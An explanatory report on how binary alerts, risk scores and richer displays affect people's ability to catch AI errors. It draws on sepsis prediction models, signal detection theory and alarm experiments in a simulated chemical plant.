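# How binary alerts, risk scores and richer displays affect people's ability to catch AI errors

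## Alerts, scores, trends and raw signals: what a supervisor sees

Many AI systems work under a human supervisor, who receives the system's output and remains responsible for the decision. For example, hospital software estimates which patients are getting worse, and cockpit systems warn pilots of ice on the wings. Such a system may draw on dozens of measurements, yet the supervisor often sees only a light that is on or off, or a single number. This saves time, but it can also remove information the supervisor needs to notice that the AI is wrong.

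One example is a hospital ward where an AI estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that begins when the body's response to an infection goes out of control. Sepsis can kill within hours, but the standard test, a blood culture, takes at least eight hours, according to *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Staff therefore have to make decisions with incomplete information, which makes an early warning appealing.

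One such tool used on real hospital wards is the Epic Sepsis Model, part of the patient-record software of the US company Epic Systems. It computes a score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025 (figure cited in Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

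### One patient, five displays

In this invented example, a 68-year-old woman had bowel surgery two days ago. At 2 pm the AI gives her a score of 31, above the ward's threshold of 25. Her nurse could see this in any of five forms. The times in the table are rough guesses, meant only to show the order of magnitude.

| Form of output | What the nurse sees | What is missing | Time to take in |
|---|---|---|---|
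| Binary alert (on or off) | Sepsis alert: on | Distance from the threshold, direction, reasons | A second or two |
| Graded alarm (three or more levels) | Amber, the middle of three levels | Differences within a level, direction, reasons | A second or two |
| Risk score | 31 out of 100 | Direction, reasons | Seconds, if she knows what 31 means on this ward |
| Trend of the score | 9 at 8 am, 14 at 10, 22 at noon, 31 now | Which measurements drove the rise | Several seconds |
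| Raw vital signs | Heart rate up from 84 to 112, temperature 38.4 °C, blood pressure down to 98/60, no lactate result yet | The AI's weighing of these signs | Minutes, and clinical training |

A second patient, in the next bed, also has a score of 31, but his was 60 this morning, before the antibiotics began to work. The alert, the amber light and the number are the same for both patients, so a supervisor can tell them apart only by the trend and the vital signs.

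*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) notes that Epic's score ranks patients by risk but is not an absolute probability. A score of 31 therefore does not mean a 31% chance of sepsis. The meaning of a score also varies between health systems. Wong and colleagues looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of septic patients at each of four US health systems and got 14, 29, 35 and 37. At those thresholds, our patient would set off an alert in only two of the four systems.

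Besides taking time to read, a display can interrupt its users and make information hard to reach. Zhang and colleagues interviewed six clinicians who had used an older version of Epic's module. Hospital policy required staff to answer each alert with a note, and one participant described silencing an alert for 15 or 30 minutes, after which it fired again. An emergency physician estimated the existing load at more than 20 interruptions an hour. The software also listed the factors that had contributed to a score, but the list took too many clicks to reach, and only one of the six knew it existed. Another physician admitted that he looked only at the colour of the score and then followed his own routine, in effect using the number as a graded alarm. Interviews with six people recruited through acquaintances cannot establish how common this is, but they are a reason not to assume that supervisors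 use everything on a screen.

### What a thousand patients teach the supervisor

A sepsis-detection AI can raise a false alarm for a patient who does not have sepsis or miss one who does. A supervisor who relies on the AI then makes the same error, by treating the first patient for sepsis or leaving the second untreated because no alert appeared.

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the ward and 50 of them are septic. The AI flags 80% of the septic patients and 10% of the others.

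| | Septic | Not septic | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 | 40/135, about 30% |
| Silence | 10 | 855 | 865 | 855/865, about 99% |

The 30% is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and the 99% is the negative predictive value, the share of non-alerts that are correct. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, stress that both depend on how common the event is as well as on the quality of the alarm. If the same AI were used on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 are septic, it would produce 8 true alerts and 99 false ones. The positive predictive value would fall to about 7%, and the negative predictive value would rise to 99.8%.

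*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites the classic case of breast cancer screening, which has the same figures. The test finds 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have the disease. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, yet many people, including physicians, think 80% do. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

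Alerts in real hospitals are, if anything, less reliable than those in the invented ward. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters, of which 2.2% to 7.1% involved sepsis, depending on the health system. At the threshold that caught 60% of the septic patients, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct, and 97% to 99% of encounters without an alert did not involve sepsis. In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they judged each hospital stay once, by its highest relevant score. They found 24 for every true one when they judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what staff experience.

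Experience on the ward therefore teaches a supervisor that an alert is usually wrong and a silence almost always right. Both beliefs are accurate, but the second can mislead. Although 99% of its silences are correct, the AI still misses one septic patient in five, and those 10 patients are hard to notice among the 855 who are fine. The gap is wider in Tuttle and colleagues' data, where 98.5% of silences were correct but the AI gave no warning in the eight hours before onset for 38% of the stays in which sepsis developed. Day-to-day work gives the supervisor little sense of that miss rate. Manzey and colleagues assume that operators learn the two predictive values more or less accurately, but not the share of real events that the alarm catches.

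Checking alerts also takes far less time per septic patient found than checking cases with no alert. If reading a chart takes five minutes, going through all 135 alerts takes about 11 hours and finds at most 40 septic patients, or one every 17 minutes. Going through the 865 cases with no alert takes 72 hours and finds at most 10, or one every seven hours. No ward will do that routinely. Anything that helps a supervisor catch misses has to work at a glance or narrow the search to a few patients.

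### Complying, relying and checking

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means not acting while it is silent. A nurse who calls the doctor at every alert complies fully, and if she leaves the other 865 patients alone, she also relies fully. People who get many false alarms tend to start ignoring alerts, but a nurse who does this may still assume that patients without an alert are fine.

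The supervisor can also cross-check an alert, or the absence of one, against the raw data before accepting or rejecting it. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a two-step decision. The supervisor first judges whether the output is trustworthy enough to follow or poor enough to ignore, and checks the data only if it is neither. The second step is impossible with some alarms, such as a remote smoke detector, because they provide nothing further to look at.

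Cross-checks take attention away from other tasks. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tracked the eye movements of 65 engineering students in a flight simulation, where some had an alarm to help them monitor four engine gauges. Students whose alarm missed 5 of every 16 faults gave the gauges as much attention as students who had no alarm. They still found more faults than the group without an alarm, but the alarm no longer freed their attention for other tasks.

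### How to measure whether people catch errors

Overall accuracy is a bad measure of how well a supervisor catches AI errors. The ward's AI is right about 895 of 1,000 patients, so a supervisor who follows it blindly is 89.5% accurate but catches none of its 105 errors. A supervisor who treats nobody is 95% accurate but leaves all 50 septic patients untreated.

The error detection rate is the share of the AI's 105 wrong outputs that the supervisor overturns. It means little without the rate of wrong overrides, the share of correct outputs that the supervisor rejects, because someone who overturns everything catches every error but also rejects all 895 correct outputs.

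Signal detection theory, a standard tool of perception research, combines the share of wrong outputs rejected and the share of correct outputs rejected into two measures. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells flawed outputs from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting an output. Sensitivity is usually calculated as d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of correct outputs rejected), where z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to oversight, treating the AI's faulty outputs as the thing to detect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same two measures in a study where language models act as the overseer.

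Suppose one nurse rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. Her d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. A colleague rejects 90% of wrong outputs and 50% of correct ones, so his d′ is 1.28 − 0, or 1.28. He catches far more errors, mostly because he rejects outputs more readily, but he is worse at telling good outputs from bad. A new display could likewise make people more suspicious of everything, and a study that reported only the errors caught would make it look like a success.

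False alarms and misses also need separate counts. A supervisor who dismisses 76 of the 95 false alerts but never looks for errors when there is no alert catches 72% of the AI's errors and none of its misses. Onnasch and colleagues measured the human contribution separately for this reason. Students with the least reliable alarm caught about 75% of the faults it missed, compared with about 51% for students with the most reliable alarm, although with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. Even so, person and alarm together performed best with the most reliable alarm until the last of the three sessions, when the groups with alarms performed about equally.

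Research on AI advice has a further term, overreliance. In the strict sense it means following the AI when it is wrong and so doing worse than one would have done alone. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, insist that it is a behaviour and not an attitude: a nurse may distrust the system and follow it anyway because the shift is busy. (This literature uses plain "reliance" for following any advice, which is broader than Meyer's sense.)

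A looser definition counts every acceptance of wrong advice, and the choice of definition changes the results. If a nurse would have overlooked a case of sepsis on her own and the AI also gives no alert, her case counts as overreliance under the loose definition but not under the strict one, because the AI left her no worse off. To apply the strict definition, researchers have to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their decision.

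That procedure yields two ratios, which von Felten and colleagues also use. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out right stays right against wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the share in which a person who started out wrong switches to correct advice. Ideally both equal 1. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead reports how often users give in when they disagree with a wrong AI and how often they hold out when they disagree with a correct one. For yes-or-no questions, these failure rates are one minus the two ratios.

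All of this applies better to the laboratory than to the hospital ward, where few nurses write down a diagnosis before the alert goes off. Having to give an answer first may itself make people harder to sway.

### Two meanings of "more information"

If a bare alert hides too much, a designer can add two kinds of information. One is detail about the AI's verdict, meaning its overall judgement of the case, such as a level, a number, a curve, a range of confidence or a list of reasons. The other is evidence, such as the heart rate, the lactate result or the wound itself. Of the five displays in the first table, only the vital signs are evidence. The trend of the score is a series of verdicts, though it may look like data about the patient.

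Raw signals can help a supervisor spot bad input, which also distorts the alerts, scores and trends derived from it. Suppose a loose sensor reports a heart rate of 150 and pushes a healthy patient's score up to 31. The alert, the amber light, the score and its trend would all be wrong, and a narrow confidence range would make the error more convincing. A nurse who sees the reading of 150 beside a man calmly eating his lunch can quickly spot the problem. Missing input has a similar effect. One emergency physician told Zhang and colleagues that following the tool would put her department three to four hours behind its own diagnoses. The researchers attribute such delays to observations not yet entered into the record when a patient arrives. A more detailed verdict would not supply these missing cues, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the ability to detect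 the relevant cues as a precondition of successful monitoring.

Evidence has drawbacks too, because it takes longer to read and the supervisor has to weigh it, perhaps less well than the AI would. Some displays try to supply both a verdict and evidence. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype, SepsisLab, that elaborates its verdict by plotting the risk score's past course and its forecast for the next four hours inside a shaded band of uncertainty. It also ranks the missing laboratory tests by how much each would narrow the band, so a doctor who orders one, such as the lactate test, gets new evidence about the patient. The six clinicians who evaluated the prototype liked it, but that doesn't show that they would catch more of its mistakes.

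## What theory predicts when a score is cut to an alert

Probability theory can show the best performance a perfect supervisor could achieve with each display. The usual tool is again signal detection theory, here applied to two observers, the AI and the human, both trying to detect the event itself (sepsis, for instance) rather than a flaw in the AI's output.

### Two observers with noisy evidence

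*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applied the theory to cockpits, power-plant control rooms and automated factories, where a human cross-checks an automated monitor's alerts.

Each observer reduces what they see to a single quantity, the strength of their evidence that the event is happening. This evidence tends to be stronger when the event is present, but some healthy patients look ill and some septic patients look well. In the simplest version, the evidence follows one normal curve when the event is present and another when it is absent, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the curves' centres is the observer's sensitivity, d′. An observer with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and one with a d′ of 3 is right 93% of the time if events and non-events are equally common. The criterion is the cut-off above which the observer declares an event.

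In these terms, a risk score gives the supervisor the AI's evidence in full, while a binary alert shows her only whether that evidence met the AI's criterion. She combines either one with her own evidence, such as how the patient looks and talks.

An ideal supervisor then needs two cut-offs for her own evidence, a lower one after an alert and a higher one after a silence. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) derives both from Bayes' rule. On the invented ward in the previous section, the odds against sepsis are 95 to 40 after an alert, or about 2.4 to 1, and 855 to 10 after a silence, or about 86 to 1. If a needless treatment were as bad as a missed case, the nurse should treat a flagged patient once her own observations are 2.4 times as likely in a septic patient as in a healthy one, and an unflagged patient once they are 86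 times as likely.

Missing sepsis is much worse than treating someone needlessly. If it is 20 times as bad, the two factors fall to 0.12 and 4.3. The nurse should then treat flagged patients unless her own observations are clear evidence against sepsis, and unflagged patients only if her observations are clear evidence for it. The second factor is 36 times the first under either weighting of the two errors. Meyer and Kuchar note that the best gap between the two cut-offs depends only on the AI's quality, not on how bad each error is or how skilled the supervisor is.

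So a supervisor who uses the alert well will show some compliance and some reliance. Even a perfect supervisor will let many of the AI's misses through, because she is right to require stronger evidence of a problem when there is no alert.

Engineers usually set the AI's alert threshold where the AI performs best alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting did not give the best result for the human and AI together, and that designers could gain a lot by taking the human's workload into account.

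### How much the full score is worth

Suppose that the event occurs in half of all cases and that misses and false alarms are equally bad. The AI has a d′ of 1.5 and the supervisor has a d′ of 1.0. Their evidence is independent, meaning that among patients with the same true condition, the AI's measurement errors are unrelated to the supervisor's.

An observer working alone does best with a cut-off midway between the two curves. The observer is then right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The human is therefore right Φ(0.5) = 69.1% of the time, and the AI Φ(0.75) = 77.3%.

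The supervisor now receives the AI's binary alert. Alerts and silences are each right 77.3% of the time, so the odds in favour of the AI's call are 0.773/0.227, or 3.41 to 1. Her best cut-off moves by ln(3.41)/1.0 = 1.23 standard deviations, down after an alert and up after a silence. She agrees with the AI with probability Φ(0.5 + 1.23) = 95.8% when it is right, and overrules it with probability Φ(0.5 − 1.23) = 23.3% when it is wrong. Overall she is right 0.773 × 0.958 + 0.227 × 0.233 = 79.4% of the time.

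With the full score, she can add the two pieces of evidence, weighting each by its d′. The combined sensitivity is √(1.5² + 1.0²) = 1.80, which gives her an accuracy of Φ(0.90) = 81.6%. Meyer and Kuchar take the formula for combined sensitivity from a 1964 paper by Pollack and Madans.

| Out of 10,000 cases | AI alone | Ideal human with alert | Ideal human with full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected (of 2,266) | 0 | 529 (23.3%) | 895 (39.5%) |
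| Correct AI calls overturned (of 7,734) | 0 | 325 (4.2%) | 466 (6.0%) |
| Right in the end | 7,734 | 7,938 | 8,163 |

Her accuracy differs by only about two percentage points between the alert and the score, but the share of AI errors she corrects rises from about 23% with the alert to about 40% with the score. She also overturns more of the AI's correct calls with the score. Her d′ for telling wrong outputs from right ones, calculated as in the previous section, rises from 1.0 to about 1.29, so she is better at spotting errors as well as more willing to object.

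The score helps because it shows which calls were close. In this example, 53% of the AI's errors fall where it puts the chance of the event between 32% and 68%, compared with only 23% of its correct calls. If the AI raises a false alarm with a score of 54%, a supervisor who can see the score needs only slight evidence to the contrary, and will overrule the AI 64% of the time. A supervisor who sees only the alert must treat it like any other alert, and will overrule it 23% of the time.

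But the score makes confident errors harder to catch. If the AI raises a false alarm with 95% confidence, an ideal supervisor who sees the score overrules it less than 1% of the time, while one who sees only the alert still overrules it 23% of the time. Seeing the score makes an error harder to catch whenever the AI's confidence is above 77%, which is the case for about a quarter of its errors. Calls made with 95% confidence are nearly always right, so a supervisor who sees the score needs stronger evidence of her own to overrule one that is wrong.

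A graded alarm splits the alert and the silence into a strong and a weak version each. With the boundary between strong and weak at 82% confidence, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 80.9%, which closes about 70% of the gap between the alert and the full score.

The loss from cutting a score to an alert also depends on how good the AI is relative to the human. Meyer and Kuchar computed the best combined d′ for a binary alert and a supervisor whose own d′ is 1. The last column comes from the square-root formula.

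| AI's d′ | Human's d′ | Best combined d′ with alert | Best combined d′ with full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.06 | 2.24 |

When the human and the AI are equally sensitive, the alert preserves most of the benefit of combining their judgments. When the AI is twice as sensitive as the human, the human could add 0.24 to the AI's d′ with the score but only 0.06 with the alert. This suggests that as AI systems improve, reducing their output to an alert loses a growing share of what a human could contribute.

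All this assumes that the score helps distinguish the AI's wrong calls from its right ones. Li and Steyvers call this property metacognitive sensitivity in *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper that shares its title with the study of language-model overseers mentioned earlier. It differs from calibration, which means that calls made with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. An AI that gives every call 75% confidence and is right on three-quarters of them is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't help people find the errors.

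Li and Steyvers show that a less accurate AI can support better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In their formula, a person who is right on 70% of cases, whether or not the AI is right, reaches 76.9% with an AI that is right 75% of the time and whose confidence averages half a standard deviation higher when it is right than when it is wrong. She reaches 81.5% with an AI that is right only 70% of the time but whose confidence averages one and a half standard deviations higher when it is right.

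### When the human's evidence repeats the AI's

Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person checking an alert has evidence independent of the AI's. But a nurse who checks an alert by reading the chart is often looking at the same numbers the AI has just processed, so Meyer and Kuchar think their estimates are probably too high.

In the extreme case, the supervisor's evidence is a copy of the AI's with enough added noise to lower d′ from 1.5 to 1.0. She is still right 69.1% of the time on her own. But once she has the score, her own evidence adds nothing, because the score already contains everything in it that bears on the patient. With only the alert, she may be able to guess that the score was near the midpoint, but any score above the midpoint still favours the event, so she has no reason to overrule the alert. With either display, she and the AI together are right 77.3% of the time, the same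 as the AI alone, and she corrects none of its errors.

When the two sets of evidence partly overlap, accuracy is in between. If their noise has correlation r, the square of the combined d′ is (d′₁² + d′₂² − 2r·d′₁·d′₂)/(1 − r²). In the example, accuracy with the full score is 81.6% at r = 0, 78.9% at r = 0.3, 77.7% at r = 0.5 and 77.3% at r = 0.67, the case of the blurred copy.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) make the same point in terms of marginal value, which is how much better a person could decide with the AI's signal than with her own information alone. This gain can be far less than the signal is worth by itself. They then subtract a penalty for using the signal badly. The mistake they study is correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's recommendation as new evidence although it rests partly on facts they have already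 taken into account.

In the blurred-copy case, a supervisor who double-counts in this way would be right 76.1% of the time with the full score, which is worse than the AI alone. She would be right 77.0% of the time with only the alert, so someone who double-counts can do better with less information. Amin and colleagues find that the harm depends on the overlap. When there is little overlap, even people who double-count benefit from AI. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes them do worse than they would alone, and only a strong AI helps. When overlap is high, it is best to leave the decision to the human alone or, once the AI is good enough, to the AI alone.

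In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared the errors of people and large language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found positive correlations. Asking the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

They also prove that positive correlation between a person's errors and the AI's is a particular problem when she doesn't know how good the AI is. If she knows exactly how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, any information that doesn't duplicate her own will help her. If she knows only that the AI is somewhat informative, she can still guarantee an improvement as long as its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. With positively correlated errors, the guarantee requires the AI to be better, or her judgement to be noisier, in proportion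 to the correlation, which brings the AI closer to replacing her judgement than to complementing it.

### When looking takes effort

So far we have assumed that the supervisor gets her own evidence without effort, and gets the same amount whatever the AI outputs. In practice she has to order a test or open a chart to get it, and an alert may change whether she thinks that is worth doing.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models this choice. A person starts with a belief about which of several possible states is true, such as what is wrong with a patient. She updates that belief on the AI's advice by Bayes' rule, decides how much effort to put into gathering more evidence, and then acts. She maximises the value of the decision minus a penalty for that effort. The paper's main measure, called "decision quality" below, leaves out the penalty because a patient cares about the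 treatment and not about the doctor's effort.

Their first theorem gives a test for when advice can do harm. It considers how the average quality of a person's final decision depends on her starting belief, given that she gathers whatever evidence she finds worthwhile. Advice replaces one starting belief with several possible ones that average out to the original. If the graph of quality against starting belief is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, no advice can lower average quality. Otherwise, some binary signal lowers it.

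By the second theorem, the graph is always convex when there are only two possible states. AI advice then never lowers average decision quality, whatever the available actions and payoffs, and for a broad family of evidence costs. With two states, advice can only make one more likely and the other less so, so it cannot draw the person's attention from one distinction to another. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt had earlier proved the result for a narrower case with two actions.

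The theorem also implies that, in a two-state problem, a score leads to decisions at least as good on average as an alert does. The theorem holds for every starting belief, including the one a person has just after an alert. Showing her the score at that point gives her one more piece of advice, which on average cannot make her decisions worse.

With three states, the guarantee fails. In the paper's example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be a low-risk case, a severe case, or someone the treatment would harm. Not treating is worth 0 in all three states. The cost of evidence is the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

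| Patient's state | Share of patients | Value of treating | Treated without AI | Treated with AI | Contribution without AI | Contribution with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% | +0.133 | 0 |
| Treatment harmful | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% | −0.026 | 0 |
| Severe | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% | +0.257 | +0.300 |
| Total | | | | | 0.364 | 0.300 |

Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to investigate. She treats most of the severe cases, nearly half of the low-risk ones and hardly any of the patients the treatment would harm. Her decisions are worth 0.364 on average, and she gives up 0.244 to get the evidence.

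Now an AI raises an alert for every severe case and for nobody else. After an alert, she treats at once. Of the patients without an alert, one-third are low-risk and two-thirds would be harmed by treatment. Telling these two groups apart with certainty would lose her 0.64 per patient and gain her at most 0.33. Chen and colleagues show that partial evidence is not worth gathering either, so she stops investigating and treats none of them. With the AI, she treats the severe cases she used to miss and no longer harms the few patients she used to harm, but the low-risk patients lose their treatment, and decision quality falls by 17.6%.

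In this example, the alert is never wrong and the doctor reasons correctly. She is better off after costs, at 0.300 instead of 0.120, but this gain is not guaranteed. In another constructed case, with a different cost of evidence and a different signal, decision quality falls by 22.5% and the value after costs falls by 21.1%.

A sepsis alert only separates sepsis from no sepsis, but a patient with a fever after surgery could have sepsis, a drug reaction or a blood clot in the lung. If the nurse stops looking for a cause because no alert appears, they may also miss conditions that the AI was never meant to detect.

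More detailed advice can lead to worse decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever a harmful signal exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it. In one numerical example with a safe middle option, quality is 5.36 without AI, 4.42 with a coarse binary signal and 5.72 when the AI reveals the true state. Making advice easier to read can lower decision quality for the same reason. In another example, quality is 3.47 for a person who can interpret the AI's signal without effort and 3.71 for someone who ignores it because interpreting it takes too much effort.

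The size of the harm varies widely. The paper also models a triage task with three urgent categories, each worth 30 when classified correctly, and a routine one worth 5. A binary signal that often raises the probability of the routine category leads people to pay less attention to telling the urgent ones apart, but quality falls by only 0.6%. When evidence has an entropy cost, advice never lowers quality in this kind of task if all categories are equally important or if there are only three categories in total.

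These results are proofs and constructed examples, so they don't show how often real alerts have this effect. The model also assumes a person who knows how common each state is and how reliable the AI is, and who can choose exactly what evidence to gather. A hospital offers a fixed set of tests, and its rules may require some of them whatever the nurse believes. Still, the mechanism requires only that a supervisor checks less when checking seems less worthwhile, and experiments on cross-checking can measure that.

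### Supervisors who weigh evidence imperfectly

All these models except the double-counting variant describe a supervisor who weights each piece of evidence correctly. The main known departure is that people move their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the cut-off. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research had attributed this strategy to people who work with binary aids.

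If the supervisor in the worked example shifts her cut-off by half the ideal amount, she is right 77.4% of the time and loses almost all of the gain over the AI alone. She corrects 45% of the AI's errors, nearly twice as many as the ideal supervisor with the same alert, but she also overturns 13% of its correct calls. If she shifts by twice the ideal amount, she is right 77.8% of the time. Too much trust does little harm here because the AI is the better observer. With a poor AI, too much trust does more harm than too little, and Meyer and Kuchar show that it can make a person perform worse than she would alone. In the experiments they review, people tended to give too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones.

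People can gain much less from a binary recommendation than an ideal person would. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged whether the person in a photograph was over 21, then saw a binary AI recommendation. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, while the AI's recommendations were right 76.3% of the time. In the two-observer model, an ideal person with the same starting accuracy and independent evidence would have reached about 76.5%, so participants made less than a third of the ideal person's gain.

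People can misread the raw evidence too. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deepfakes, which are videos manipulated by AI. Of the seven visible clues in their analysis, a flickering face was the one that the AI used best and that could have improved unaided participants' judgements the most. Seeing the AI's prediction helped participants use this clue better, but they still used it much less well than the AI did.

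## Alarm experiments in the laboratory

How often alerts are right affects whether a supervisor looks at the raw data after one. To measure this effect, Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant control room.

About six containers of the finished product passed a checkpoint each minute, and an automatic system checked the molecular weight of the product in each one. It showed a green light if the weight seemed fine and a red alarm if it seemed too high. Participants then had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass. At the same time, they had to keep the plant supplied with chemicals by subtracting one number from another and ordering the difference.

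The alarm always went off for 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only how many containers were faulty, which moved the positive predictive value from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Group | Faulty containers | Alarms that were correct | Green lights that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% group | 5% | 10% | 98% |
| 30% group | 18% | 30% | 93% |
| 50% group | 33% | 50% | 86% |
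| 70% group | 54% | 70% | 72% |
| 90% group | 81% | 90% | 41% |

Participants first judged 100 containers for practice, and a buzzer sounded after every wrong decision. The researchers then told them how often the alarm was right. In the main task, participants gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each miss or false alarm. They also earned 1.5 points for each correct order, and part of their pay depended on their total.

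### Alarms that nobody can check

In the first experiment, 56 students had no raw data and could only obey or ignore the alarm. By the second block of 100 containers, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all of them. In the three groups whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

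After many false alarms, people respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In a 1995 experiment that Manzey and colleagues review, people reacted quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct but slowed when only 25% were.

Ignoring the alarms earned the most points. Without raw data, participants could not tell a true alarm from a false one, so the best policy for the 30% group was to ignore every alarm and be right 70% of the time. Another 16 of the 35 responded to some alarms and ignored others. In the 30% group, people who did this responded to 47% of alarms on average, which would make them right about 51% of the time. The remaining three responded to nearly every alarm.

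The best policy depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The 30% group should respond to every alarm if a missed fault is more than 2.3 times as bad as needless rework, and the 10% group should do so if it is more than nine times as bad. Manzey and colleagues therefore recommend that dangerous workplaces where staff can't check alarms require them to respond to every one, as airline pilots usually must when the collision-avoidance system sounds. Where more than half of the alarms are correct and nobody can check them, the researchers would automate the response, since people obey nearly every alarm anyway.

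### What changes when people can look

The second experiment gave 80 students access to raw data. To check a container, they picked it from a menu and waited two seconds for an image of its heat distribution, which always showed whether the product was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on the orders.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Nobody in the 10% and 30% groups ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and only two of these 32 people ignored more than half in the second block. Most of them checked almost every alarm, even though the image usually showed that nothing was wrong. The 90% group checked far less often, and five of its 16 members obeyed nearly every alarm in the second block without looking.

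As a result, people with bad alarms made better decisions about their alarms than people with good alarms did. The middle column below shows how often someone would be right without looking at any raw data if they ignored every alarm in the first two groups and obeyed every alarm in the last two.

| Group | Right under the best policy without checks | Right with raw data available |
|---|---|---|
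| 10% group | 90% | 98% |
| 30% group | 70% | 95% |
| 70% group | 70% | 82% |
| 90% group | 90% | 87% |

The 90% group did slightly worse than if it had obeyed every alarm. Since a check always gave the right answer, these participants must have ignored some alarms.

Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most when an alarm was right half the time, and least in the 10% and 90% groups, where they could guess with 90% accuracy. The model by Chen and colleagues in the previous section, in which people gather evidence only when it seems worth the effort, would predict something similar. But although both errors carried the same penalty, the 90% group readily took a one-in-ten risk of reworking a good container, while the 10% group rarely took the same risk of letting a faulty one through.

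Perhaps the story about a chemical plant made misses feel more dangerous. The researchers also suggest that people forgive themselves more easily for a mistake made by following a system than for one made by ignoring it. Whichever explanation is right, people are least likely to catch the rare false alarms from a system that is usually right.

This checking took time away from the orders. The three groups with the least reliable alarms sent an average of 61 correct orders per block, compared with 75 in the same three groups of the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", but a rough calculation suggests it was wasteful only in the 10% group. That group saw about 42 alarms per block. Judging 98% of them correctly instead of 90% meant three or four more correct decisions, worth about 13 points, but sending 14 fewer correct orders lost it 21 points. In the 30% group,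 which saw about 47 alarms, checks led to about 12 more correct decisions, worth 47 points. Between 13% and 26% of the sepsis alerts described earlier were correct, so their reliability falls between that of these two groups, and a missed case of sepsis is far more serious than a needless check.

### Longer checks and busier people

In the third experiment, checks took longer, about 14 seconds, because the 60 students had to inspect both the temperature and the pressure of a container. All five groups checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

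Extra work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to replace the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. The 10% group now ignored most of its alarms, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. The 70% group obeyed most of its alarms without checking them. Only the 30% and 50% groups still checked alarms more often than they obeyed or ignored them.

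With 12 people per group, the exact rates are uncertain, but the comparison suggests that quicker checks may not be enough if the supervisor has too much else to do. On a busy ward, a nurse might stop opening charts after alerts even if each chart takes only seconds to read.

### Dividing the alert into levels

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the graded alarm in 1988. Its simplest form divides a binary system's alerts into yellow warnings, which are often false, and red alarms, which are usually true. People can then ignore the warnings without also ignoring the alarms.

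*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared binary and graded alerts, each with and without access to raw data. The binary alerts were right 43% of the time. In the graded version, red alarms were right 88% of the time and yellow warnings 29%. Without raw data, participants responded to about 70% of binary alerts, 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings.

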